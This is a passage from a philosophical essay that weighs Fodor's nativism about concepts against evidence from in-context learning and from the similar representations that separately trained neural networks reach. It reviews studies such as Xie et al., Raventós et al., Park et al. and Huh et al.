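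Their explanation starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A document usually sticks to one subject and format. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a latent concept, and they argue that a model handles a prompt in the same way, by inferring the latent concept that its examples share. For a finite list of latent concepts, the prediction is

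p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are only two latent concepts, one in which nationalities follow names and one in which occupations do. They start out equally probable, and each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under the nationality concept. The probability of that concept is then 91 percent after one example, 99 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, their share of the prediction shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer, so the prediction comes to depend almost entirely on the right one.

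The proof has to account for the difference between prompts and training documents. In a prompt, "Mahatma Gandhi" might come straight after "German", which hardly ever happens in a biography. Xie and colleagues showed that the inference still works if each example provides enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. They also trained small networks on artificial documents, and the networks learned from prompts only when the documents had latent concepts.

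Learning from a prompt is very close to what Fodor called belief fixation, because the examples change the probabilities of the options without adding new ones. The Bayesian description also fits this kind of learning more naturally than it fits weight training, because the model has access to its whole prompt at every step.

However, the proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the fixed family that produced the pretraining documents, so the theory can't show that models never learn anything else from a prompt. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that the right concept is hard to locate when the examples are improbable under every concept from pretraining.

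Xie and colleagues also use "concept" in an unusual sense. Their latent concept is a set of probabilities for how a document moves from one hidden state to the next. It describes a kind of text and, unlike the concept DOG, isn't a constituent of thoughts. The theory says only that a network's predictions match those of an ideal reasoner who has a list of such concepts, not that the network contains the list. Fodor's circularity argument, however, requires the learner itself to represent the options.

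*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of something like selection in real language models, with ordinary concepts. In its reverse dictionary task, a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. The prompt first gives examples of other descriptions paired with their words. LLaMA3-70B produced exactly the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24.

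The researchers also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the described things were to one another. After one example, the pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. Prompts with different examples led to nearly the same structure, as one would expect if the structure came from pretraining and the prompt only brought it into use.

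In another test, the researchers gave the model a description paired with a wrong label, such as a capital letter or a random string, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other words, the model increasingly gave the ordinary word instead. This result fits the nativist's view well, but the study could hardly have found a new concept, because every concept in it already had a familiar name.

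### From a list of tasks to a family

To find out whether a model can learn something outside its list of options, researchers need to know what is on the list. Nobody can write one down for the text of the internet, so Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used artificial tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gives up to 16 pairs of an input x, also eight numbers, and a target

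y = w·x + noise

The transformer has to predict the target for the next input. Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks at random from a Gaussian distribution and pretrained the transformer on only those tasks, with new inputs and noise each time. They then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

They compared it with two ideal methods. The list method estimates w as a weighted average of the M pretraining tasks:

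ŵ = Σpᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢ·x)²/2σ²)

A task gets more weight the better it fits the pairs in the prompt. This is the best possible method for tasks on the list. Ridge regression ignores the list and calculates w from the prompt:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X contains the inputs so far, Y contains their targets, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. Ridge regression is the best method for new tasks from the Gaussian distribution.

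The two methods can give different estimates even when w is a single number. Suppose the list contains only −1 and 2, the new task is w = 1, and the prompt gives the pair x = 1, y = 1. The list method estimates 1.99, while ridge regression gives 1/1.25 = 0.80. After four such pairs, the list method estimates 2.00 and ridge regression gives 4/4.25 = 0.94. As more pairs are added, the ridge estimate approaches the correct value of 1, while the list method puts more and more probability on the wrong value, 2.

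With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made the transformer less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above. Above the threshold, the transformer also solved new tasks about as well as any method could, including tasks halfway between two tasks on the list.

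The result is surprising because the list method would have achieved a lower loss in pretraining. A blurred memory of the list doesn't explain the result either. When Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the list with a small cloud of similar ones, the method still did worse on new tasks than the transformer, even with the best cloud size. The transformer also hadn't seen tasks from every region of the possibilities. Doubling the number of entries in w only about doubled the threshold, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the possibilities evenly grows exponentially with the number of entries.

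A transformer above the threshold can go beyond the list of tasks it has seen, but the nativist can answer that it is still choosing from a wider family. Every test task was a weighted sum of eight inputs, with weights from the same Gaussian distribution, and none was a curve. Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally new", which is fair relative to the list but not to the family. They also call the learning non-Bayesian because it doesn't match Bayesian inference over the list, but ridge regression is Bayesian inference over the whole family.

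This reply is fair, but it gives up most of what made the list useful to a nativist. The family has infinitely many members, and the formula for ridge regression calculates ŵ from the prompt without comparing any candidates. More importantly, the network learned the family in training, along with the prior that guides its learning from a prompt. The same architecture behaves like the list method after training on 64 tasks. When the researchers drew the pretraining tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones than a Gaussian, the transformer learned the best method for that distribution instead.

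### Familiar words in new positions

A prompt can also change how a model represents words it knows well. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence of words by walking randomly from neighbor to neighbor, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only that sequence. Then they averaged the model's activity for each word over the most recent 50 tokens. After a long enough walk, a plot of these averages along their two main directions of variation looked like the grid.

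They measured the change with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighboring words. If "apple", "car" and "bird" are neighbors in that order, with representations at 0, 5 and 1 on a line, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the representations move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. The model wasn't just repeating neighbors it had already seen once or twice, because that strategy would have produced a different learning curve.

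The old meanings remained alongside the new ones. Llama represents the days of the week in a circle in their usual order. When the prompt arranged the days around a ring in a different order, the usual circle stayed in the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still predicted the next day in the prompt correctly.

Old meanings also appear to persist in some behavioral tests. In *KoAGE* (2026), which tests models on newly coined Korean words, even a correct definition didn't seem to override a model's earlier analysis of a familiar word. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) warns that such tests, which measure only the model's predictions, provide little evidence about whether its representation of a word's meaning has changed.

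Park and colleagues connect their result with the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. On that theory, new neighbors could give "apple" a new meaning. Fodor would probably say that the model has learned only where "apple" is on a grid, just as someone can learn a seating plan without getting a new concept of any guest. Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. Neighbors on the grid also appear next to each other in the prompt. If the activity for each word carries traces of the word before it, averaging that activity will bring neighbors closer even if nothing in the model represents a grid.

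One way to test whether the model uses the grid is to give it another task that depends on it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if researchers can read it from the model's activity but it plays no part in the response. They reproduced the grids in four open models, which reliably named a valid next word when continuing the walk. The models struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, although the internal grids were just as good.

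Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule after the walk, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to another word. The open models got at best about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some open models exceeded 75 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models had almost no trouble once the prompt gave the coordinates. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may do better.

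If the model can use a representation only to continue the same sequence, the representation isn't available to reasoning in general, so it doesn't meet that condition for being a concept. The stated coordinates worked far better, but they also fit the nativist's description, because they combine numbers and words that the model already understood.

### One new word in a frozen model

Training a single new word falls between prompting and ordinary training. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and used gradient descent to adjust only its embedding, keeping every existing weight fixed. Each training example was a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word names, and a suitable reply. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) points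 out that this method guarantees the model's output stays the same whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven kinds of answer. They measured how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed. For instance, the ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. They also asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model turn its replies into an instruction, and tested how well the instruction worked in place of the word.

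| Kind of answer | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Long answer | 36% | 39% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% |

The model had never seen a description of any of these words, but it described the wrong answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

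A nativist can cite this as support. The frozen layers determine what any embedding can do, and in most cases ordinary English had nearly the same effect as the new word. One result suggests that an unexpected English word could already produce the same behavior. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose vocabulary nobody had changed.

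But frozen layers aren't enough to show that the model already had the concept. Zhong and Andreas also froze the random middle layers of their transformers, and the embeddings still had to learn to arrange numbers around circles. The evidence that Gemma already had a concept comes from the instructions and synonyms, and it is weaker where these work poorly. For example, the instruction for frequent use of "like" closed only a third of the gap.

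Another invented word stood for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. Hewitt and colleagues trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When asked for such high-probability answers, the model succeeded 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent with five examples in the prompt. The new word also worked fairly well when combined with the others. This property is the best candidate here for something the old vocabulary couldn't convey, though five examples are a weak test of what that vocabulary can do.

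How much outside information a model needs seems to depend on the model. Ten examples in a prompt were enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro to do quite well with the seven simpler words, while Gemma did far worse. Someone who thinks concept possession comes in degrees would say that Gemini possessed the concepts to a higher degree.

*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word's embedding only on definitions, which brings the method even closer to the flurg prompt. A definition can therefore affect a frozen model either as text in the prompt or through an embedding that remains in its vocabulary. Whether this effect lasts is poor evidence of whether the model has gained a new concept.

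### Learning at two levels

The flurg example took for granted that a model can combine meanings it finds in a prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this ability with prompts that define invented word endings:

| Request | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
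| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

According to the definitions, the answer is "wug-or-nak", which combines two endings that never occur together in the prompt. A model that copies the ending of the closest example, "big one zud", will answer "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right form, six clearly preferred the copy, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion gave the right form.

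Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. The model could apply each ending separately, and produce the combinations shown in the prompt, hundreds of billions of tokens before it could produce the one missing from the prompt. Only after about 1.5 trillion tokens did it choose the correct form from four options more often than chance, and it began to write that form on its own after about 3.6 trillion.

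Yang and colleagues used a smaller model to test whether the habit of copying was hiding an ability the model already had. They penalized the attention heads that favored copying until those heads gave almost no weight to the copied ending, but the model still never wrote the right form. A related model did gain the ability after further training on documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Yang and colleagues conclude that training has to build the ability rather than unblock it.

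This matters for Fodor's argument, which assumes that a learner can already combine concepts. FLURG is easy to explain as a combination of GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR if the learner has that ability. In these models, training had to supply at least some of it.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes two levels of learning. Pretraining teaches the model a space of latent concepts, and a prompt then evokes concepts from that space. Turing's distinction between permanent and ephemeral rules applies at both levels. The weights are ephemeral rules during training, but they become the permanent rules while the model reads a prompt, because only the model's activity changes then.

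If we accept this picture, we concede a good deal to Fodor about prompts. What a model can learn from a prompt depends on what its weights allow. Many prompts work by indicating which existing concept to use or by combining several, and this can fairly be called belief fixation or the construction of complex concepts. People do much the same when they learn a word from a dictionary.

But this doesn't show that the space of options was unlearned, just as using a dictionary doesn't show that a person was born understanding the words in its definitions. The transformer trained on 64 tasks and the one trained on 32,768 had the same architecture but learned from prompts differently because their training differed. To extend the nativist's argument to pretraining, one would have to show that gradient descent also selects among options the network already represents, and selection at the level of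 prompts is no evidence that it does.

Prompts may also sometimes do more than select representations the model already has. A clear example would be a representation that a prompt produces and the model can use in new tasks, but that isn't a combination of existing ones. Models can use FLURG, but it has a definition. The grids are new arrangements, but models can barely use them. Hewitt and colleagues' word for probable answers comes closer, but producing it took gradient descent.

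## Why separately trained networks reach similar representations

Two networks that start from different random weights almost never end up with the same weights, even if they have the same architecture and train on the same examples. If their representations are still alike, the explanation has to be something the networks share, such as their data, design or task, and not their starting weights. A shared representation looks learned if it comes from common experience, and more like an innate endowment if it comes from a common design. Testing for shared representations first requires a definition of what it means for two networks to represent things in the same way.

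### Comparing distances

Churchland identified concepts with regions in a space of hidden-unit activity. In 1992, Fodor and Lepore objected that this doesn't explain what it means for two minds to share a concept. On Churchland's view, concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. If two networks have different numbers of hidden units, their spaces don't even have the same number of dimensions.

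Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match, because only the distances between points matter. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same stimuli and record the hidden activity for each one.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

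Rotating, reflecting, shifting or evenly stretching a network's representation space does not change the result. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a related method to neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain activity with computer models.

The table uses the card network to show what the method can detect. It compares three sets of weights that give the same answer to every card: the tidy solution, the same solution with its signs flipped, and one with a hidden unit for "green but not triangular" and another for "triangular but not green".

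| Pair of cards | Tidy | Sign-flipped | Other division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither / green only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither / triangular only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither / both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Green only / triangular only | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Green only / both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangular only / both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tidy and sign-flipped versions have a correlation of 1, although h1 responds to flurgs in one and to everything else in the other. The tidy solution and the other division have a correlation of −0.79, so networks can give all the same answers and still organize the cards in nearly opposite ways.

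Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different codes for the same measurements of reflected light, as if the networks were species with different eyes. Correlations between networks with the same code but different random starts were above 0.87. Across three of the codes, they were still above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same code.

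An untrained layer with enough units roughly preserves the distances in its input, so two untrained networks could also score high on similarity. That doesn't seem to explain the similarity here, because after training in the second experiment, the correlation between hidden distances and input distances was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

### Similar activity and similar content

Churchland considered Laakso and Cottrell's result a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, said that it answered a different question. Laakso and Cottrell had compared patterns of activity across networks with different numbers of units, but the objection was about content, and it would take a further argument to show that networks with similar activity also have similar content.

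Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who locates ROCK on only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person gives rocks the same positions on those three but also has a dimension for animacy, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The two concepts match on every shared dimension, yet it would be odd to call them similar. There seems to be no principled rule for how much the extra dimensions should count.

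They also doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if someone could define it. We explain a person's actions by finding the same content in their beliefs and desires. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds has a reason to go there. If they know that the shop sells only imitation diamonds, they no longer have that reason, however similar the stones are.

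Fodor and Lepore are right that distances don't determine content. Suppose another network has exactly the weights of the tidy solution, but its two inputs indicate whether a sound is loud and whether it is high-pitched. If we pair green with loud and triangular with high-pitched, the correlation between the two networks' distances is 1, although one network deals with cards and the other with sounds. Laakso and Cottrell would reject that pairing because they label each point by the stimulus that produced it. But that means causes help to fix what a point means, and Fodor and Lepore ask why causes alone shouldn't fix it.

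On Fodor's theory of content, two networks share the concept DOG if each has a state that depends on dogs in the right way, however different their activity is otherwise. Similar distances between representations in the two networks would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared concept. Comparing these distances can still help us find out what shapes a network's representations, which is the question that matters for learning.

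### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if some networks train on images and others on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Images and text are like shadows cast by the same world, and networks trained on either can learn to represent that world.

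Their measure asks whether two networks agree about which items are closest to each other. For each item i, let Aᵢ be its k nearest neighbors in one network and Bᵢ its k nearest neighbors in the other. The score is

m = average over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| is the number of neighbors the two lists have in common.

Suppose a vision model places five pictures on a line, with a dog at 0, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a car at 10 and a truck at 12. A language model places their captions at the same points, except that the cat is at 1 and the wolf at 3. With k = 2, each animal has the same two nearest neighbors in both models. The car and the truck each have only one neighbor in common, because their second-nearest neighbor is the cat in the vision model and the wolf in the language model. The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. Unrelated models would average 0.5, which is high because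 each item has only four possible neighbors.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and k = 10. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means the best-matched models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. Chance for a single pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the score is far above chance but still far from showing a single shared representation. Huh and colleagues leave open whether it reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

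The choice of measure also matters. Huh and colleagues say they first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to a measure that compares only close neighbors, arguing that two models' representations don't need to match on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

### Correcting for chance

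*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual similarity scores can rise with network size even if the networks' representations have nothing in common.

First, width can inflate similarity scores, because unrelated activity patterns match by chance when a layer has many units and researchers test few items. CKA gives a score of about 0.5 for two layers of pure random noise if each has as many units as there are test items. The comparisons of vision and language models included layers with up to eight times as many units as items. The nearest-neighbor score is much less affected, because its chance level depends on k and the number of items, and researchers can hold both constant.

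The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures many times, repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and find the score τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

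(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction, but only at 0.45 afterward. For the nearest-neighbor score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations among things. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to nearest-neighbor overlap.

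There is little evidence that vision and language models are converging by Laakso and Cottrell's standard, which requires the same distances between representations. Sharing nearest neighbors is a weaker standard, but it may be closer to what matters for concepts. A mind that groups dogs together can have the concept DOG without representing dogs at any exact distance from trucks.

Shuffling corrects for accidental matches, but two *untrained* vision networks can also match because both preserve some of the similarity already present among the pictures. To find out what training contributed, researchers should therefore compare untrained networks as well. This is less of a concern when comparing a vision model with a language model, since a picture's raw pixels and its caption's words have little obvious similarity to preserve.

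Philosophers have raised objections that better statistics can't answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures of this kind can't determine what a representation is about. If two networks both group foxes at dusk with dogs, their agreement doesn't settle whether the group means *dog* or *dog or fox at dusk*. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. That objection seems easy to answer, since Huh and colleagues can say that networks converge on one representation *of* reality. The first objection is harder to answer. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues add that comparing distances can also mislead researchers about the mechanism behind a representation.

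### Neurons that recur

A stricter test is whether individual units have the same function in different networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded the activity of every feed-forward unit on 100 million tokens, then matched each unit in one model to the unit in each other model whose activity had the highest correlation with its own.

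With so many units to choose from, the best match will be fairly good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for the best match after randomly mixing the units of each layer in the other model. They subtracted this correlation from the original one, averaged the difference over the other four models, and called a unit universal if the average was above 0.5. For example, if a unit's best matches averaged 0.85 in the original models and 0.30 in the mixed versions, the difference would be 0.55 and the unit would count.

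Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in the medium-sized GPT-2 (about 1.3 percent) counted as universal, compared with 4.2 percent in the small one. The universal units were usually easy to interpret. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. On average, 4.7 percent of units were universal after 100,000 steps and 5.7 percent after 300,000, and over 80 percent of the units that were universal at one snapshot were still universal at the next. A good share had already formed by the first snapshot, so the study doesn't show when they first appeared. Nandan and colleagues also report that disabling the universal units changed the models' predictions far more than disabling all the others, which make up about 95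 percent of the total. This result would be remarkable, and it needs to be replicated.

The low percentages show that random starts strongly affect which unit does what, but the networks may still represent the same things. One network could represent a feature with a single unit, and another could represent the same feature with a combination of many units. Laakso and Cottrell's method would find such a match, but a search for matching units would miss it.

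### Translating without a dictionary

Huh and colleagues suggested that if representations converge, it should be possible to find a mapping between two models without examples of matching items. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that some language models produce to summarize a passage. They trained a translator on embeddings from two models that had been given different texts, so it had no matching pairs to learn from. The training rewarded translations that resembled the second model's embeddings and that matched the originals when translated back. The translations came close to the embeddings the second model would give the same passages.

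This goes beyond Laakso and Cottrell's method, which needs a label for each point. If the shape of the space is enough to match the points, the relations among representations narrow down what each could stand for much more than the example of cards and sounds suggests. With four cards, many pairings fit equally well, but with thousands of texts, nearly all the wrong pairings produce visible mismatches. Fodor and Lepore could still reply that the translator matches embeddings, and that we know what the embeddings are about only because we know which texts produced them.

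### Data, design or task

The networks in these comparisons share structure in their data, biases of their architecture and training method, and an objective, any of which might explain why their representations are similar. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one factor and keep the other two fixed. If the representations are still similar, the networks didn't need to share the factor that changed.

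Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the data. Let P(a) be how often a occurs, and P(a,b) how often a and b occur close together. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(a,b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leashes in 5 percent, and both in 2 percent. If dogs and leashes appeared independently, they would appear together in 0.5 percent of scenes. The actual rate is 4 times that, and the natural log of this ratio, 1.39, is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the best such network makes the dot product of two items' representations equal to their PMI plus a constant. If every picture and every sentence corresponded to exactly one event in the world, pictures and sentences would have the same PMI values, and networks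 trained on either would learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument holds only approximately. It still implies that fuller captions should make the two kinds of model's representations more similar, and Huh and colleagues found that they do. But they tested this by using a language model to shorten detailed captions, then giving the different versions to models that were already trained. Their result therefore shows the effect of more detailed inputs, not of training on more detailed captions.

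Testing the data explanation requires changing the training examples. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned link. One network had trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places, yet the combined network still worked well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. The data explanation would predict this, because edges appear in all photographs while dogs appear in only some. But the two networks had also learned different categories, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the data.

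The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues collected allow a better-controlled comparison. Forty-nine of them share an architecture and a training objective but were trained on different sets of images, some synthetic. If the shared design were enough to produce similar representations, all 49 should have them. In their main analysis, Huh and colleagues instead group the models by performance, and find that the strong ones have similar representations while those of the weak ones vary.

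A small result from Laakso and Cottrell points the same way. Their fourth code ignored the light measurements and numbered each sample by its place in a list. Networks with this code learned the same color names as the others, but in the second experiment the correlation between the two groups was only about 0.3. They think shorter training was the likely cause. If they are wrong, the result shows that a shared task isn't enough to produce similar representations when the inputs are related to one another in different ways.

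Examples never determine a single solution, so networks that reach similar solutions may share a bias toward them. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks favor simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. One can test the role of architecture by varying it while keeping the data the same, as Laakso and Cottrell did on a small scale by changing the number of hidden units. If quite different architectures produced similar representations, that would rule out a bias peculiar to one of them as the explanation, but not a bias they all share. The vision and language models in the main comparison were all transformers trained by gradient descent, so they have a good deal in common besides the world their data describe.

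To test the role of gradient descent, researchers need to compare networks trained by it with networks trained in some other way. The two skull-drawing networks are a rare example of such a pair, and their hidden units were organized very differently. The training method may explain the difference, but so may the goal, because only the network trained by gradient descent had a fixed picture to copy.

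Huh and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that vision networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained to predict labels. Networks therefore don't always need the same objective to reach similar representations, but the objective can still make a difference. Vision models trained on pictures together with their captions matched language models better than other vision models did, and the match got worse after further training to classify photographs.

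Huh and colleagues think the *number* of tasks matters more, because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Suppose, for example, that the card network gets a second output, which must indicate whether a card is both green and triangular. The tidy solution can do this easily, because h2 already responds to such cards. The other division works for the first task, but the second rules it out, because it produces practically the same hidden activity for a card with both properties as for a card with neither.

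This evidence doesn't show how much each of the three explanations contributes, and several of the comparisons changed more than one thing at a time. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the random seed, which is the right way to measure the effect of initialization, but it can't show which of the shared factors produced the units that recurred.

### What convergence means for nativism

If similar representations come from structure in the data, they are good evidence of learning, because networks trained on differently structured data would have formed different ones. A nativist can correctly point out that the networks also needed a shared bias to generalize in the same way. But a preference for simple solutions is not specific to any subject, so it is the kind of innate bias that empiricists accept. The nativist would need evidence of a bias toward particular contents, such as networks that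 formed the same representation of dogs whatever data they were trained on.

Fodor's theory of innate attractors also predicts convergence, because the attractors would lead people who had seen different doorknobs to the same concept. Gradient descent has something like attractors too, since the weights move toward low points in the loss. But the loss is calculated from the examples, so the low points move when the examples change. In the card network, changing the correct answers would give the tidy solution a high loss. The architecture limits where the low points can be, but they aren't fixed in advance as innate attractors would be.

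Convergence alone is therefore not enough to decide between Fodor's account and learning. The two predict different results when the architecture stays the same and the structure of the data changes. If the networks learn their representations, those representations should change with the data, whereas innate attractors would still lead the networks to the same ones, at least if the new data were rich enough to start the process.

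If separately trained networks didn't reach similar representations, that would count against innate attractors, but it wouldn't show that the networks hadn't learned. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, doubling every number (and wrapping around) only relabels the numbers, because 113 is prime, and every true sum stays true. Doubling turns a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 28, and other multipliers turn it into a wave of any other frequency. Neither the task nor the architecture favors one frequency over another, so the frequencies a network uses must depend on its random start and the random selection of training pairs. If two independent runs both learned to add and each used five of the 56 frequencies, they would have fewer than one in common on average.

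Networks trained on addition from different random starts would share a method but few of their waves. Each would still have learned its waves through training, and would have learned something else if the correct answers had been different. The random starting numbers contain no information about addition, so they are a poor candidate for innate knowledge, even if, as a nativist might say, they determine which waves each network learns.

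Failure to converge would be a bigger problem for anyone who wants learning to explain why people *share* concepts. Cain raised this worry about children, whose experience may not show which kind of hidden essence matters. If learners with similar experience often ended up with different representations, something else would have to explain how they understand one another. Correction by other speakers might explain it, by ruling out solutions that were good enough for one learner alone, much as the card network's second output does. Or people might share a concept whenever their representations depend on the same things in the world, as Fodor believed, even if those representations differ inside their heads.
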